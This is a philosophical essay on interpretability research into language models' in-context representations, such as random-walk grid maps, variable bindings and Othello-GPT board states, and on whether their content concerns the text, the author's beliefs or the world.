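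Because the content is assigned to the pair, the dax–B state need not be a single activation. In Feng and Steinhardt's account, it is spread over two tokens, so a researcher who examined only one would find half of it. The parts are closer together in the lookback account, where the activation at "coffee" carries the marks for Carla and the cup as well as its own.

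## Maps built from a random walk: product or by-product

Researchers have found mechanisms that read variable bindings. The maps that form while a model reads a random walk are a harder case because, although they are clearly new, it is doubtful that the model uses them as maps.

### How the map forms

In *ICLR*, Park and colleagues placed sixteen common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. A walk started at one word and moved at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B received only the visited words, in order, and predicted the next one. Its accuracy was the total probability it assigned to neighbours of the current word.

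To see how the model represented the words, the researchers took the residual stream after layer 26 of 32 and averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the words along the first two. The plot showed no grid early in the walk, but after about 1,400 tokens the words lay in a slightly uneven grid with neighbours side by side.

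Rings and honeycombs gave similar results. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their places on the ring. When the words were days of the week in a shuffled order, the first two directions kept the ordinary weekly circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

The researchers measured how well the activations fitted the graph with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

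E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply, and Park and colleagues concluded that the reorganisation allows the model to do the task.

They also considered whether the model just copies neighbours it has already seen. If one earlier appearance of a word were enough, accuracy after l tokens on a graph of n words would be about

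1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For a grid of 25 words, the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.87 after 50 tokens. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly and then suddenly faster, and a version of the formula that required two appearances didn't fit either. But both formulas assume that copying is perfect, so a mechanism that copied unreliably until it had seen many examples would not follow them.

### The induction explanation

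Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough to predict a valid next word. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid. An induction circuit predicts whatever followed the current word earlier, so its prediction is always a neighbour too, and it needs no information about the grid as a whole.

Arditi reproduced the original result, with accuracy reaching about 0.90 after a thousand tokens. Arditi then ranked all 1,024 of the model's attention heads by how much they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on unrelated text, and set the outputs of the highest-ranked ones to zero.

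| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Removing 32 random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. The second row is the most informative because it shows that the model can have the grid and still predict badly. The grid may contribute to prediction, but it can't replace the induction heads.

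The third row suggests that the grid comes from previous-token heads, which mix information about the preceding word into each word's activation. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a word's average activation contains a little information about each of its neighbours. To test whether this mixing could produce a grid, Arditi started with sixteen random vectors, one for each word, and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. PCA showed no pattern before this step and a clear grid after it.

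### A map of four words

The effect is easy to check by hand with the words "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand" at the corners of a square, in that order, so that apple is next to bird and sand but not milk. The check starts with vectors that make every pair of words equally different, then adds to each word's vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
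|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, 0, ½) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| milk | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
| sand | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½, 1) |

Before mixing, every word is √2, or about 1.41, from every other. After mixing, neighbours are exactly 1 apart and opposite corners are still 1.41 apart, which matches the sides and diagonals of a square. The four points also lie in one plane, so a two-dimensional PCA plot would show the map without distortion.

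An induction circuit needs only the tags that record which word came before. It never compares the distance between apple and bird with the distance between apple and milk, so it doesn't need this map.

The tidy layout also depends on averaging. Only one word comes before "apple" at any point in a walk, so a single activation contains some of "bird" or some of "sand", but not half of each. When Arditi plotted 200 activations separately, those for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for the two words. An in-context state has to exist in the model, but part of the grid may exist only in the researchers' averages. The model could compute such averages itself, since attention can combine many positions, but the plots don't show that it does.

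Mixing can also explain the days of the week. Adding to a vector leaves the original in place, so the old circle and the new ring can both be present.

Arditi accepts that the toy model leaves some things unexplained. Real attention heads transform the information they move rather than simply adding it. It is also unclear why the grid appears so late when previous-token heads are active from the start. Smoother averages can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues used a 50-token window regardless of the walk's length.

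### Removing and moving the map

Ransome (2026) replicated the map and tried to reconcile the two accounts in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*. Using ten prompts with the same words in the same places, Ransome deleted the three activation directions that captured most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%.

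Deleting the map also added to the damage from removing previous-token heads. Accuracy was 28% without the 32 strongest of these heads, and 20% without the map as well, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part of how these heads help the model predict, rather than a mere side effect.

The four-word square shows why this doesn't follow. The plane of the map has two directions, one contrasting apple with milk and the other contrasting bird with sand. If we delete both, all four vectors become (½, ½, ½, ½), and no mechanism can tell the words apart. A copying circuit would fail as badly as one that used the map. In the real model, words also differ in many other directions, so deleting the map would only make them harder to distinguish, which could explain a partial loss of accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses information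 in the deleted directions, but not that it uses the layout of the words on the map.

Ransome's other results fit the mixing account well. The same words produced maps in largely different directions when arranged differently on the grid. Ransome attributes this surprising result to mixing, since a word with new neighbours has different vectors added to it.

Park and colleagues had tried moving words around the map by changing the activation of the last word in the walk so that its first two components matched those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three components raised the figure to 68%. They describe the method as rudimentary and claim only that the components have some causal role. The method has the same ambiguity as deletion, because moving "apple" to bird's place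 also makes a copying circuit more likely to treat it as "bird".

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for evidence that copying could not explain. They mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same sixteen words for both. When the input contained equal amounts of each, the activations showed both layouts, in separate sets of directions. They argue that copying would have blended the two layouts into one. But copying would add both grid neighbours and ring neighbours to each word's vector, and PCA might still separate the two layouts if they were unrelated. Running the toy model on two graphs would show whether it does.

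Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the activation at the end of a grid walk and patched it into a ring walk that ended on the same word. At layer 30, this transferred almost all of the preference for grid neighbours, and the effect extended to neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring walk. They take this as evidence against simple replay of observed steps. But the grid walk was 1,400 tokens long and had almost certainly included those pairs, so the activation this late in the model may just carry a prediction that the model had already copied from the grid walk. They conclude that copying and the inference of structure work side by side. That may be right, but copying alone could account for this result.

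### Maps that models struggle to use

A model that has a map should be able to use it for more than continuing the walk. Lepori and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They call a representation deployable for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and inert if it doesn't, even if a probe can read it. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

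The models tested were three Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-13B. The words were arranged in grids or lines of 16 or 25. As reported above, the models struggled when the walk was in the user's message rather than at the start of their own reply. Longer walks of 1,500 tokens didn't help.

In the harder format, a few formatting tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer. This changes little for a model that reads a map but a lot for an induction circuit, because the current token is now a formatting mark instead of a word from the walk. The failure is therefore roughly what the copying account predicts.

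In the second task, adaptive world modelling, copying can't directly supply the answer. After the walk, the prompt gives pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, such as "two steps down the grid", and the model must complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models got about 40% right.

Even that may overstate what they did with the map. With the two-step rule, the six example pairs and the new word use up thirteen of the sixteen words, so a model that only avoided those words would be right one time in three.

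Some models scored above 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Activations also reflected the grid less well for words in the example pairs than for the same words in the walk, so the map had not carried over to the pairs, where the task required it. Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are largely inert.

They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, which can reason at length before answering. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when given the coordinates.

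### Demonstrations and stronger models

Models have since improved on this task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the question. Each problem had its own walk and its own placement of the words, so a model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier one. The solved problems improved performance in nine models from seven families. GPT-6.1-Terra, which had to answer without reasoning first, exceeded 80% with 32 solved problems.

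Part of the gain comes from elimination. When the researchers shuffled the order of the final walk, which removes most of the information about which items are neighbours, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did clearly worse, so they must have been using the order of the walk. These models are closed, so the researchers couldn't examine their activations. A model might find the answer by reading a map or by chaining single steps retrieved from the walk.

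In the open models, demonstrations did not improve the map. In Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid, a probe for whether two words were neighbours scored 0.78 at layer 20 with no demonstrations and 0.76 with sixteen, where 0.5 is chance. But the map moved to different directions in the activations. By the last layer, the directions with no demonstrations and with sixteen overlapped by only 0.19, where 1 means identical. Words in the example pairs also came to reflect the grid more closely, which Lepori and colleagues had found lacking.

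Matsutani and colleagues tested whether three Qwen3 models used the map, with five layouts for each model. They repeatedly deleted the directions from which a probe could read the map, and compared the damage with that from deleting random directions. In all fifteen combinations of model and layout, deleting the map did more harm relative to random deletion with sixteen demonstrations in the prompt than with none. The difference was statistically significant in twelve. They conclude that demonstrations increase the use of the map, though only partially.

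The separate figures make this less convincing. The table shows how much the log-probability of the right answer falls for Qwen3-4B on the four-by-four grid.

| Directions deleted | No demonstrations | Sixteen demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Deleting the map did about the same damage in both cases. The comparison shifted because random deletions became much less harmful, as they did in all fifteen combinations. Deleting the map became more harmful in only eight of them. Perhaps demonstrations make a model more robust in general, and the map is an exception because the model now relies on it. That would support the researchers' conclusion, but only indirectly. The four-word problem applies here too, since these deletions can also blur the words' identities.

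### Whether the map has a function

Suppose the copying account is correct. Previous-token heads then have the function of tagging each position with the word before it, and the further function of helping the model predict the next word by means of those tags. By Roloff's definition, the tags inherit the second function, but the map doesn't, because it isn't how the heads help prediction. If someone could scramble the distances between the averages while keeping every tag readable, the predictions would stay the same.

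The map would then be a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. A doctor can learn a lot from the sound, as a researcher can learn about a graph by plotting activations, but the sound doesn't pump blood. As with other states that serve copying, any content the activations had would be about word order, for instance that "bird" came just before this "apple". No activation would represent where "apple" is on a grid.

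The activations can be useful even if the by-product objection is right, because the objection is only to describing them as a map. The same vector can have a function as a tag but none as a point on a map. Deleting the activations is therefore a blunt test, since it removes the tag and the map position together.

Failure on a new task is also weak evidence that a map lacks a function. Lepori and colleagues define inertness relative to a context, but something can have a proper function without performing it, as a bee's dance does in an empty hive. A map could have the function of guiding predictions and still fail to guide them because of a few formatting tokens.

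The map's function could also be narrow. If training favoured maps only for predicting the next word, a model might be unable to use one for a two-step rule. Similarly, bees don't use a dance to find a spot twice as far away as the nectar, and this isn't taken as evidence that the dance isn't about the nectar. But predicting the next word of a random walk is the task that copying explains best, so anyone who gives the map this narrow function needs evidence that it contributes something beyond copying.

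Success with demonstrations doesn't establish a function either, because a model may be able to use a by-product when a prompt gives it enough help, just as a person can use their heartbeat to time an egg. The map would have a derived function if training had favoured the mechanism that produces it partly because later mechanisms used such maps. This is plausible because ordinary text contains directions, floor plans and family trees, and a reader often has to work out a relation that the text never states. If so, the map could have the function of supporting such inferences even when the prompt contains no demonstrations and the model doesn't use the map.

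Whether a model has an in-context world model depends on much the same issue. Lepori and colleagues hold that a world model has to be more than an inert set of representations or a look-up table. A record of which word followed which is a look-up table, like the chart of sums in Millikan's adding machine, and it has no entry for a step that the walk never took. A mechanism that read positions off a map would have a more general function that covered such steps.

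### A state that prediction does depend on

Tracking a hidden state is more useful for predicting some other sequences. Suppose a machine has two modes and seldom switches between them. It prints F nine times in ten in the first mode and Q nine times in ten in the second. An observer who starts at even odds should be 90% confident of the first mode after seeing F, then return to even odds if the next letter is Q. The best prediction depends on this changing estimate, called a belief state, and not just on the last letter. In a random walk, by contrast, the last word alone determines which words can come next.

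Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences from 40 processes of this general kind, most designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the correct belief state from the activations, explaining 83% to 99% of its variation at the best layer. On four representative processes, Qwen3.5-9B predicted as well as a method that uses roughly the last four to eleven letters.

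The researchers then intervened on the directions that carried the belief state. Patching and steering these directions toward suitable values left the predictions about as good as normal, but substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. This is better evidence that the producer achieves its further effect through the state, as a derived function requires. It is still inconclusive, because a belief state determines the probabilities for the next letter, and the model might be using only that part of it. But the processes were new to the models, and ordinary text also comes from hidden sources, such as a speaker or a topic, that a reader has to infer. Training could well have favoured a general mechanism for inferring such sources.

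### An experiment that could decide

For the random walk, the decisive intervention would change a word's position on the map without affecting copying. A researcher could start with a walk that crosses every edge of the grid except one, say the edge between "rock" and "sand". A copying circuit would have no example of either word following the other, but the rest of the walk places them side by side. If the model gives "sand" more probability after "rock" than other words that never followed "rock", it may be using the map.

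The researcher would then shift the activation for "rock" to a distant part of the map, while holding the outputs of the induction heads at their values from the original run. If "sand" became less likely and words near the new position became more likely, something other than those heads would be responding to the shift. The shift adds traces of other words, which could raise those words' probabilities directly, so the researcher would need a control shift of the same size, made from the same word vectors in scrambled proportions. The control should not have the same effect. If it did, or if the predictions stayed the same with the induction heads held fixed, the map would be a by-product in this task.

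A positive result would show that the model now has a consumer for the map. To show that the map has a derived function, researchers would have to run similar tests on versions of the model saved during training, using ordinary text that describes routes or layouts. If blocking the response to layout raised the loss on such text, and the gradient reached the earlier heads through the layout, training could have favoured those heads for making maps as well as for tagging words.

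## Whether the inherited content concerns the text or the world

Researchers may know which mechanisms form and read a state, as they do for bindings, without knowing what the state is about. A state with a derived function has to match an adaptor, and when the state comes from a sentence in a prompt, the adaptor could be the words, what their author believes, or the situation they describe. Which of these it is makes no difference if the dax really is in box B, as the prompt says, but it matters when a prompt is false.

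### The key in the drawer

Suppose a user writes: "The key is in the drawer. The spoon is in the jar. Where is the key?" In fact the key is in the cupboard. The model links the key to the drawer and answers "in the drawer".

On the text reading, this state is true if and only if the text places the key in the drawer, so it is true. On the world reading, it is true if and only if the key is in the drawer, so it is false. On the author reading, it is true if and only if the user believes that the key is in the drawer, so it is true if the user made a mistake and false if the user lied. The model forms the same key–drawer state in every row of the table.

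| Case | User writes | User believes | Key is in | Text reading | Author reading | World reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Drawer | Drawer | Cupboard | True | True | False |
| Lie | Drawer | Cupboard | Cupboard | True | False | False |
| Lie that happens to be right | Drawer | Cupboard | Drawer | True | False | True |
| Mistaken user, misread by the model | Cupboard | Cupboard | Drawer | False | False | True |

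The text reading concerns what the text describes, not its word order, so the state should be the same if the user writes "The drawer contains the key."

### What successful predictions depended on

Under Millikan's rule, the state's content is the condition that must hold for the lookup mechanism to succeed as it did in training. In pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, the lookup succeeded when it raised the probability of the word that came next.

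Suppose the training text included a detective novel in which a key is in a drawer, and two pages later the detective opens the drawer and takes it. A model that had linked the key to the drawer would have predicted the later page better, even though the key never existed. The same is true of a manual, a diary or a forged letter. These successes have in common that the later text was consistent with what the earlier text had described. Millikan's descriptive generality requirement therefore favours the view that the inherited content concerns the text.

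The model's lookup could succeed on a false statement as long as the rest of the text was consistent with it. A frog's signal for flies is different, because a frog that caught only pellets would starve, however fly-like the pattern of light on its retina. So although the frog also detects flies only through that pattern, Millikan doesn't conclude that its signal is about the retina.

Factual writing gives the world reading more support. A diary might say that the key is in the drawer and continue, "The drawer was empty, and I found it in the cupboard." A model that expected "drawer" would predict badly here, and the key's real location helps explain why. But the tendency of things to be where diarists say they are explains a successful lookup only indirectly, by helping to keep diaries consistent. The most proximate explanation, which fixes the Normal conditions, needs only that consistency.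 The text reading therefore has the better case for mechanisms that only pre-training has shaped.

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would still predict that language well, so Grindrod doubts that learning to predict text gives a model functions directed at the world. This thought experiment alone doesn't show that a model's success would have the same explanation when the text does describe something. The detective novel is a more direct example because models learn from that kind of text.

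### What the author has in mind

An author's beliefs also affect what they write next. Suppose an inventory places the key in the cupboard three times and, by a slip, once in the drawer. The later entries will probably follow what the author believes, so a model that discounted the slip would predict them better. If training favoured a mechanism that discounts such slips, the mechanism's states could be about the author's beliefs. A plain prompt with one sentence about the key contains no sign that the words and the belief differ, so the mechanism would have nothing to discount.

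There are also limits on how well any system can work out what a speaker means. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, split the uncertainty that an utterance U leaves about the intended meaning M into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

Here C is the context. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains for a listener who knows C, and the second is the ambiguity that only C can resolve. They prove that this total limits how often anyone can recover the meaning from any representation of the utterance, even the activations of a perfect learner with unlimited text. For example, if a note reads "It's in the drawer" and "it" is equally likely to be any of four things, the uncertainty is two bits and no decoder can be right more than a quarter of the time.

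This doesn't rule out the author reading. Earlier sentences in a prompt often settle what "it" is, and a state can have the function of tracking something even if it often gets it wrong. But the author reading requires more than recovering the intended meaning. A user who lies about the key wants the model to think it is in the drawer, and the sentence conveys this while concealing what the user believes.

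### Othello-GPT

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training can select for states about the world, at least in limited domains. They note that there are far more possible descriptions than situations. A model could memorise sequences of words, or it could infer the situation they describe and predict from that. The more descriptions each situation has, the fewer parameters the model needs if it tracks the situation instead of memorising. They also cite a proof by Delétang and colleagues that minimising prediction loss is equivalent to finding the most efficient compression of the text, and they argue that text about a structured domain is compressed best by using the domain's causal structure.

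Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that probes identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then found directions in the activations that marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move. When they flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the new board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board, because they developed by helping the model predict legal moves.

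The board states are in-context states, since each exists only while the model processes one list of moves. Many of the positions will never have come up in training, so the states are also good candidates for inherited functions. But they don't help much in deciding whether the inherited content concerns the text or the world. A sentence about a key doesn't determine where the key is, but in Othello the rules and the list of moves completely determine the position, so a state that matches the record also matches the board. A program can even generate lists of legal moves without any physical board.

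Games with recording errors could distinguish the two readings. If a scribe writes down the wrong move, the players' later moves will still be legal on the real board, but some may be illegal on the board the record implies, so a model that kept strictly to the record would predict them poorly. If a model trained on many such games learned to infer the real position from the later moves, its success would depend on the board and not just on the record.

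Othello-GPT's internal workings are also less orderly than they appear from the probe results. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report research suggesting that the model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, instead of one consistent method of working out the board. Its states could still be about the board, because later processing uses them and works better when they are accurate. But the more the model's method resembles Millikan's chart of sums, the weaker the case that a state for an unfamiliar position inherits anything from that method.

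Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim because ordinary conversation lacks the fixed pieces and exact rules of games. They expect pre-training to select for states about the world only where the text gives the right kind of learning signal.

### Preference tuning

Their more confident argument concerns the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In preference tuning, people compare a model's responses, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred responses more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank pairs of responses solely by how truthful they are. The developers then use direct preference optimisation, which for a prompt x, a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋ minimises

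L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log (π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)) ] )

π gives the probabilities that the model in training assigns, and π₀ gives those of the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

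Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference tuning favours internal states because they help the model give true answers. Such states therefore have the function of tracking facts, even in a model that sometimes gets the facts wrong. They think the other usual aims of preference tuning, helpfulness and harmlessness, also depend on conditions outside language.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts that fine-tuning changes what a model's states represent, but argues that it shifts them from word statistics toward the beliefs people express in text and ratings. Word statistics are the wrong starting point for bindings, as the dax example showed.

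The claim about beliefs is stronger because, in the formula, facts affect the loss only through the judge's choice of y₊. If a judge wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward "Sydney". Changing the judge's belief would change the reward, but moving the capital would not, unless the judge heard about it. The argument for the text in pre-training is therefore an argument for the judges' beliefs here.

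A defender of the world reading can appeal to the purpose of the judging. Developers ask for truthful answers, so a reward for "Sydney" is a misfire, like the dopamine that an addictive drug releases. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the developers' intentions as well as on what training favoured. The world reading is easier to defend when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for instance when a program runs the model's code and checks the output.

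Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to make the difference between having content and lacking it, because pre-training produces most of what makes language models impressive. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-3 improved on earlier fine-tuned models in a range of language tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having content, since simple organisms can have states with content and a very capable system might have none. They hold that fine-tuning's effect on content depends on whether it introduced a new standard of success, not on how much it added to the model's abilities.

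This answers Grindrod's version of the objection, but a related worry remains about particular mechanisms. Preference tuning gives the mechanism that links names to places a new function only if tuning strengthened or preserved that mechanism because of its effect on the judged answers. If tuning only made the model more polite, the mechanism would keep the function it had before.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that two models with identical weights could differ in content. If one happened to reach those weights through pre-training alone, it would lack whatever content the other owed to preference tuning. The two models could then form identical key–drawer states, one about the key and the other only about the text. No probe could distinguish these states, so a researcher would have to know how each model was trained to determine what its state was about.

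### What a later prompt can inherit

If preference tuning did give the linking mechanism a function, the mechanism could pass it on to a state about a key that no judge had heard of, because Roloff's definition doesn't require the producer to have encountered the present adaptor before. The state would inherit the function of leading to the kind of answer that the training favoured.

But a judge who reads the key prompt can't check where the key actually is. Even a judge who cares only about accuracy will prefer "in the drawer", because the prompt is the only evidence. So for the arbitrary pairings that make bindings a good test of derived functions, preference tuning mostly rewards fidelity to the text. The argument from preference tuning is weakest for these pairings and strongest for facts that judges can check, such as the names of capitals.

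Other training examples could change this. Suppose a prompt quotes a web page that lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, then asks for the capital, and judges prefer "Canberra". A model could learn to answer correctly in two ways. It might keep the link between "capital" and "Sydney" as a record of the page and overrule it later. Or training might change the linking mechanism so that it treats sentences as evidence and forms a link only when the source is credible. In the second case, links would have helped during training because they matched the facts. A new link formed from a believable falsehood about a key would inherit the function of matching the facts, so it would be false.

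Researchers could test whether a binding only records what the text says by comparing two prompts, one in which a careful inventory lists the key as being in the drawer and one in which a known liar says it is there. If the model binds the key to the drawer equally strongly in both and discounts the liar's claim only in later processing, the binding is probably a record of the text. If the binding itself is weaker in the liar's case, the binding mechanism is responding to more than the text's description. Researchers could then check whether training favoured this sensitivity because it led to true answers.

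### Stories, suppositions and games

Suppose the user introduces the same sentences as the opening of a story. On the text reading, the standard stays the same, because the state still has to match what the text describes. On the author reading, the standard must change, because a novelist only asks readers to imagine that the key is in the drawer and doesn't believe it is there.

A defender of the world reading could say that the adaptor is now an imaginary kitchen instead of a real one. The relation would stay the same, as it does when a chameleon walks from a log onto a leaf. But the imaginary kitchen has only the features that the story and its readers' ordinary assumptions give it. Matching the kitchen therefore amounts to matching the story, and the world and text readings lead to the same verdicts.

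Suppositions require the model to keep different descriptions apart. A user might say that the key is in the cupboard, then add, "Suppose it were in the drawer. Would it survive if the desk burned down?" The model has to use the supposed location without losing the stated one. It faces the same problem in stories where characters disagree, as they can in the lookback experiments. Besides linking "key" to "drawer", the model's state must mark that link as part of the supposition or of a character's beliefs. The content of the whole state then includes that restriction.

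In a text adventure, the sentence "The key is in the drawer" can make it true that the key is there, because the game has no other facts about the key. The text and the world then agree, as they do in a correctly recorded game of Othello.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that a language model directly represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, which its makers construct, rather than the world. On this view, people mostly use the model to generate fictitious instances of this class, so nearly everything a chatbot produces resembles fiction. The argument concerns what the whole model represents, in the sense that a scientific model represents its target, and leaves open what a single activation is about. A made-up letter about a key may be a fictitious instance of a letter, but a model still has to keep track of where the letter places the key.

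### Whether any of this amounts to grounding

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that a model could meet all of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions without its states being connected to the world. Cojocariu accepts that training involves selection but questions what it selects for. A frog that strikes at nothing goes hungry, so whether its signals succeed depends on the world they are about. Training tests a language model only on whether its text is suitable. Human raters do have contact with the world, but the model has that contact only indirectly, through their judgements. On this view, teleosemantics works for organisms that are already connected to their surroundings, but it doesn't explain how that connection arises.

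Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Cojocariu says that its associations would begin to change only when the settlers' writing entered a later training set. But Cojocariu overlooks what a model can learn from a prompt. If the settlers write that there is no air outside, the model can immediately form states that reflect this and last for the length of the conversation. The example still supports the text reading, because these states follow changes in what the settlers write rather than changes on the planet.

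Cojocariu also contrasts a frog's signal, which stops when the fly is gone, with a model's states about fire, which have real fires only among their distant causes. Grindrod points out, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that people think about Aristotle and quarks through equally indirect chains. Cojocariu could reply that these people had already encountered many other things directly. But for in-context states, the contrast largely disappears if they are about the text. Replacing "drawer" with "jar" in the prompt immediately changes the binding, and during training such bindings were tested against later text. The text therefore plays both roles that the world plays for the frog. Nothing threatens the model's survival, but Millikan's definition of a function doesn't require such a threat.

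*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises a similar doubt. People can freely alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts, so nothing guarantees that a model represents the world. A theory of content can't require such a guarantee, since it has to allow for false representations. But the possibility of alteration helps to identify what training rewarded, because a model that tracked a document would have predicted it just as well if people had altered it consistently throughout.

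Cojocariu's argument therefore weakens the world reading but leaves the text reading mostly intact. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that, at least for understanding, a system can be competent in matters that concern the world without having states directed at it. A binding could support this kind of competence, since a faithful record of an accurate prompt leads to the right answer about the key.

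### Records and beliefs

The model in the example may not believe that the key is in the drawer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal state must meet to count as a belief. Millière and Buckner summarise them as accuracy (tracking truth), coherence (being logically consistent with other such states), uniformity (being readable by the same method across different subjects) and use (guiding what the model produces). Patching experiments show that bindings meet the condition of use, but on the text reading they track truth only to the extent that prompts are true.

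One person reading the user's message might conclude that the key is in the drawer, while another notes only that the message says so. If the key is in the cupboard, the first person has a false belief, but the second has made no mistake. On the text reading, the model's state is like the second person's note. If it accurately records a false prompt, it is not in error, so it would be wrong to call it a false belief about the key.

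The model's answer can still be false. If it tells the user, without qualification, that the key is in the drawer, it has moved from what the text describes to a claim about the key. This step is reasonable when the text is reliable. A later state that carries out the step could have content about the world even though the binding doesn't. An interpretationist could also attribute a false belief to the model as a whole if it then acted and answered as though the key were in the drawer.

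The experiments that Millière and Buckner review still provide only weak evidence for a general representation of truth rather than a record of the prompt. In one, Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect whether statements were true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently detected something that merely correlated with truth in the training examples.

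The choice of reading also affects how to interpret an intervention. To test whether a wrong answer comes from a misrepresentation, Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a probe reads the wrong value from the activation, then shifting the activation to the right value and seeing whether the answer improves. Suppose a researcher shifts the state from "drawer" to "cupboard" in the key prompt, and the model now answers "in the cupboard". On the world reading, the researcher has corrected a false representation, whereas on the text reading they have replaced a true representation with a false one and the answer is right by luck. Millière and Buckner accept that the test can't choose between such descriptions, since researchers can apply it only after a theory of content has supplied a standard of correctness.

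The same limit applies to monitoring. The propositional probes of Feng, Russell and Steinhardt can reveal that a model's answer differs from what it recorded from its prompt. But if the prompt is false and the model repeats it, the probe and the answer will agree, and a developer will have to check the prompt against another source to catch the mistake.
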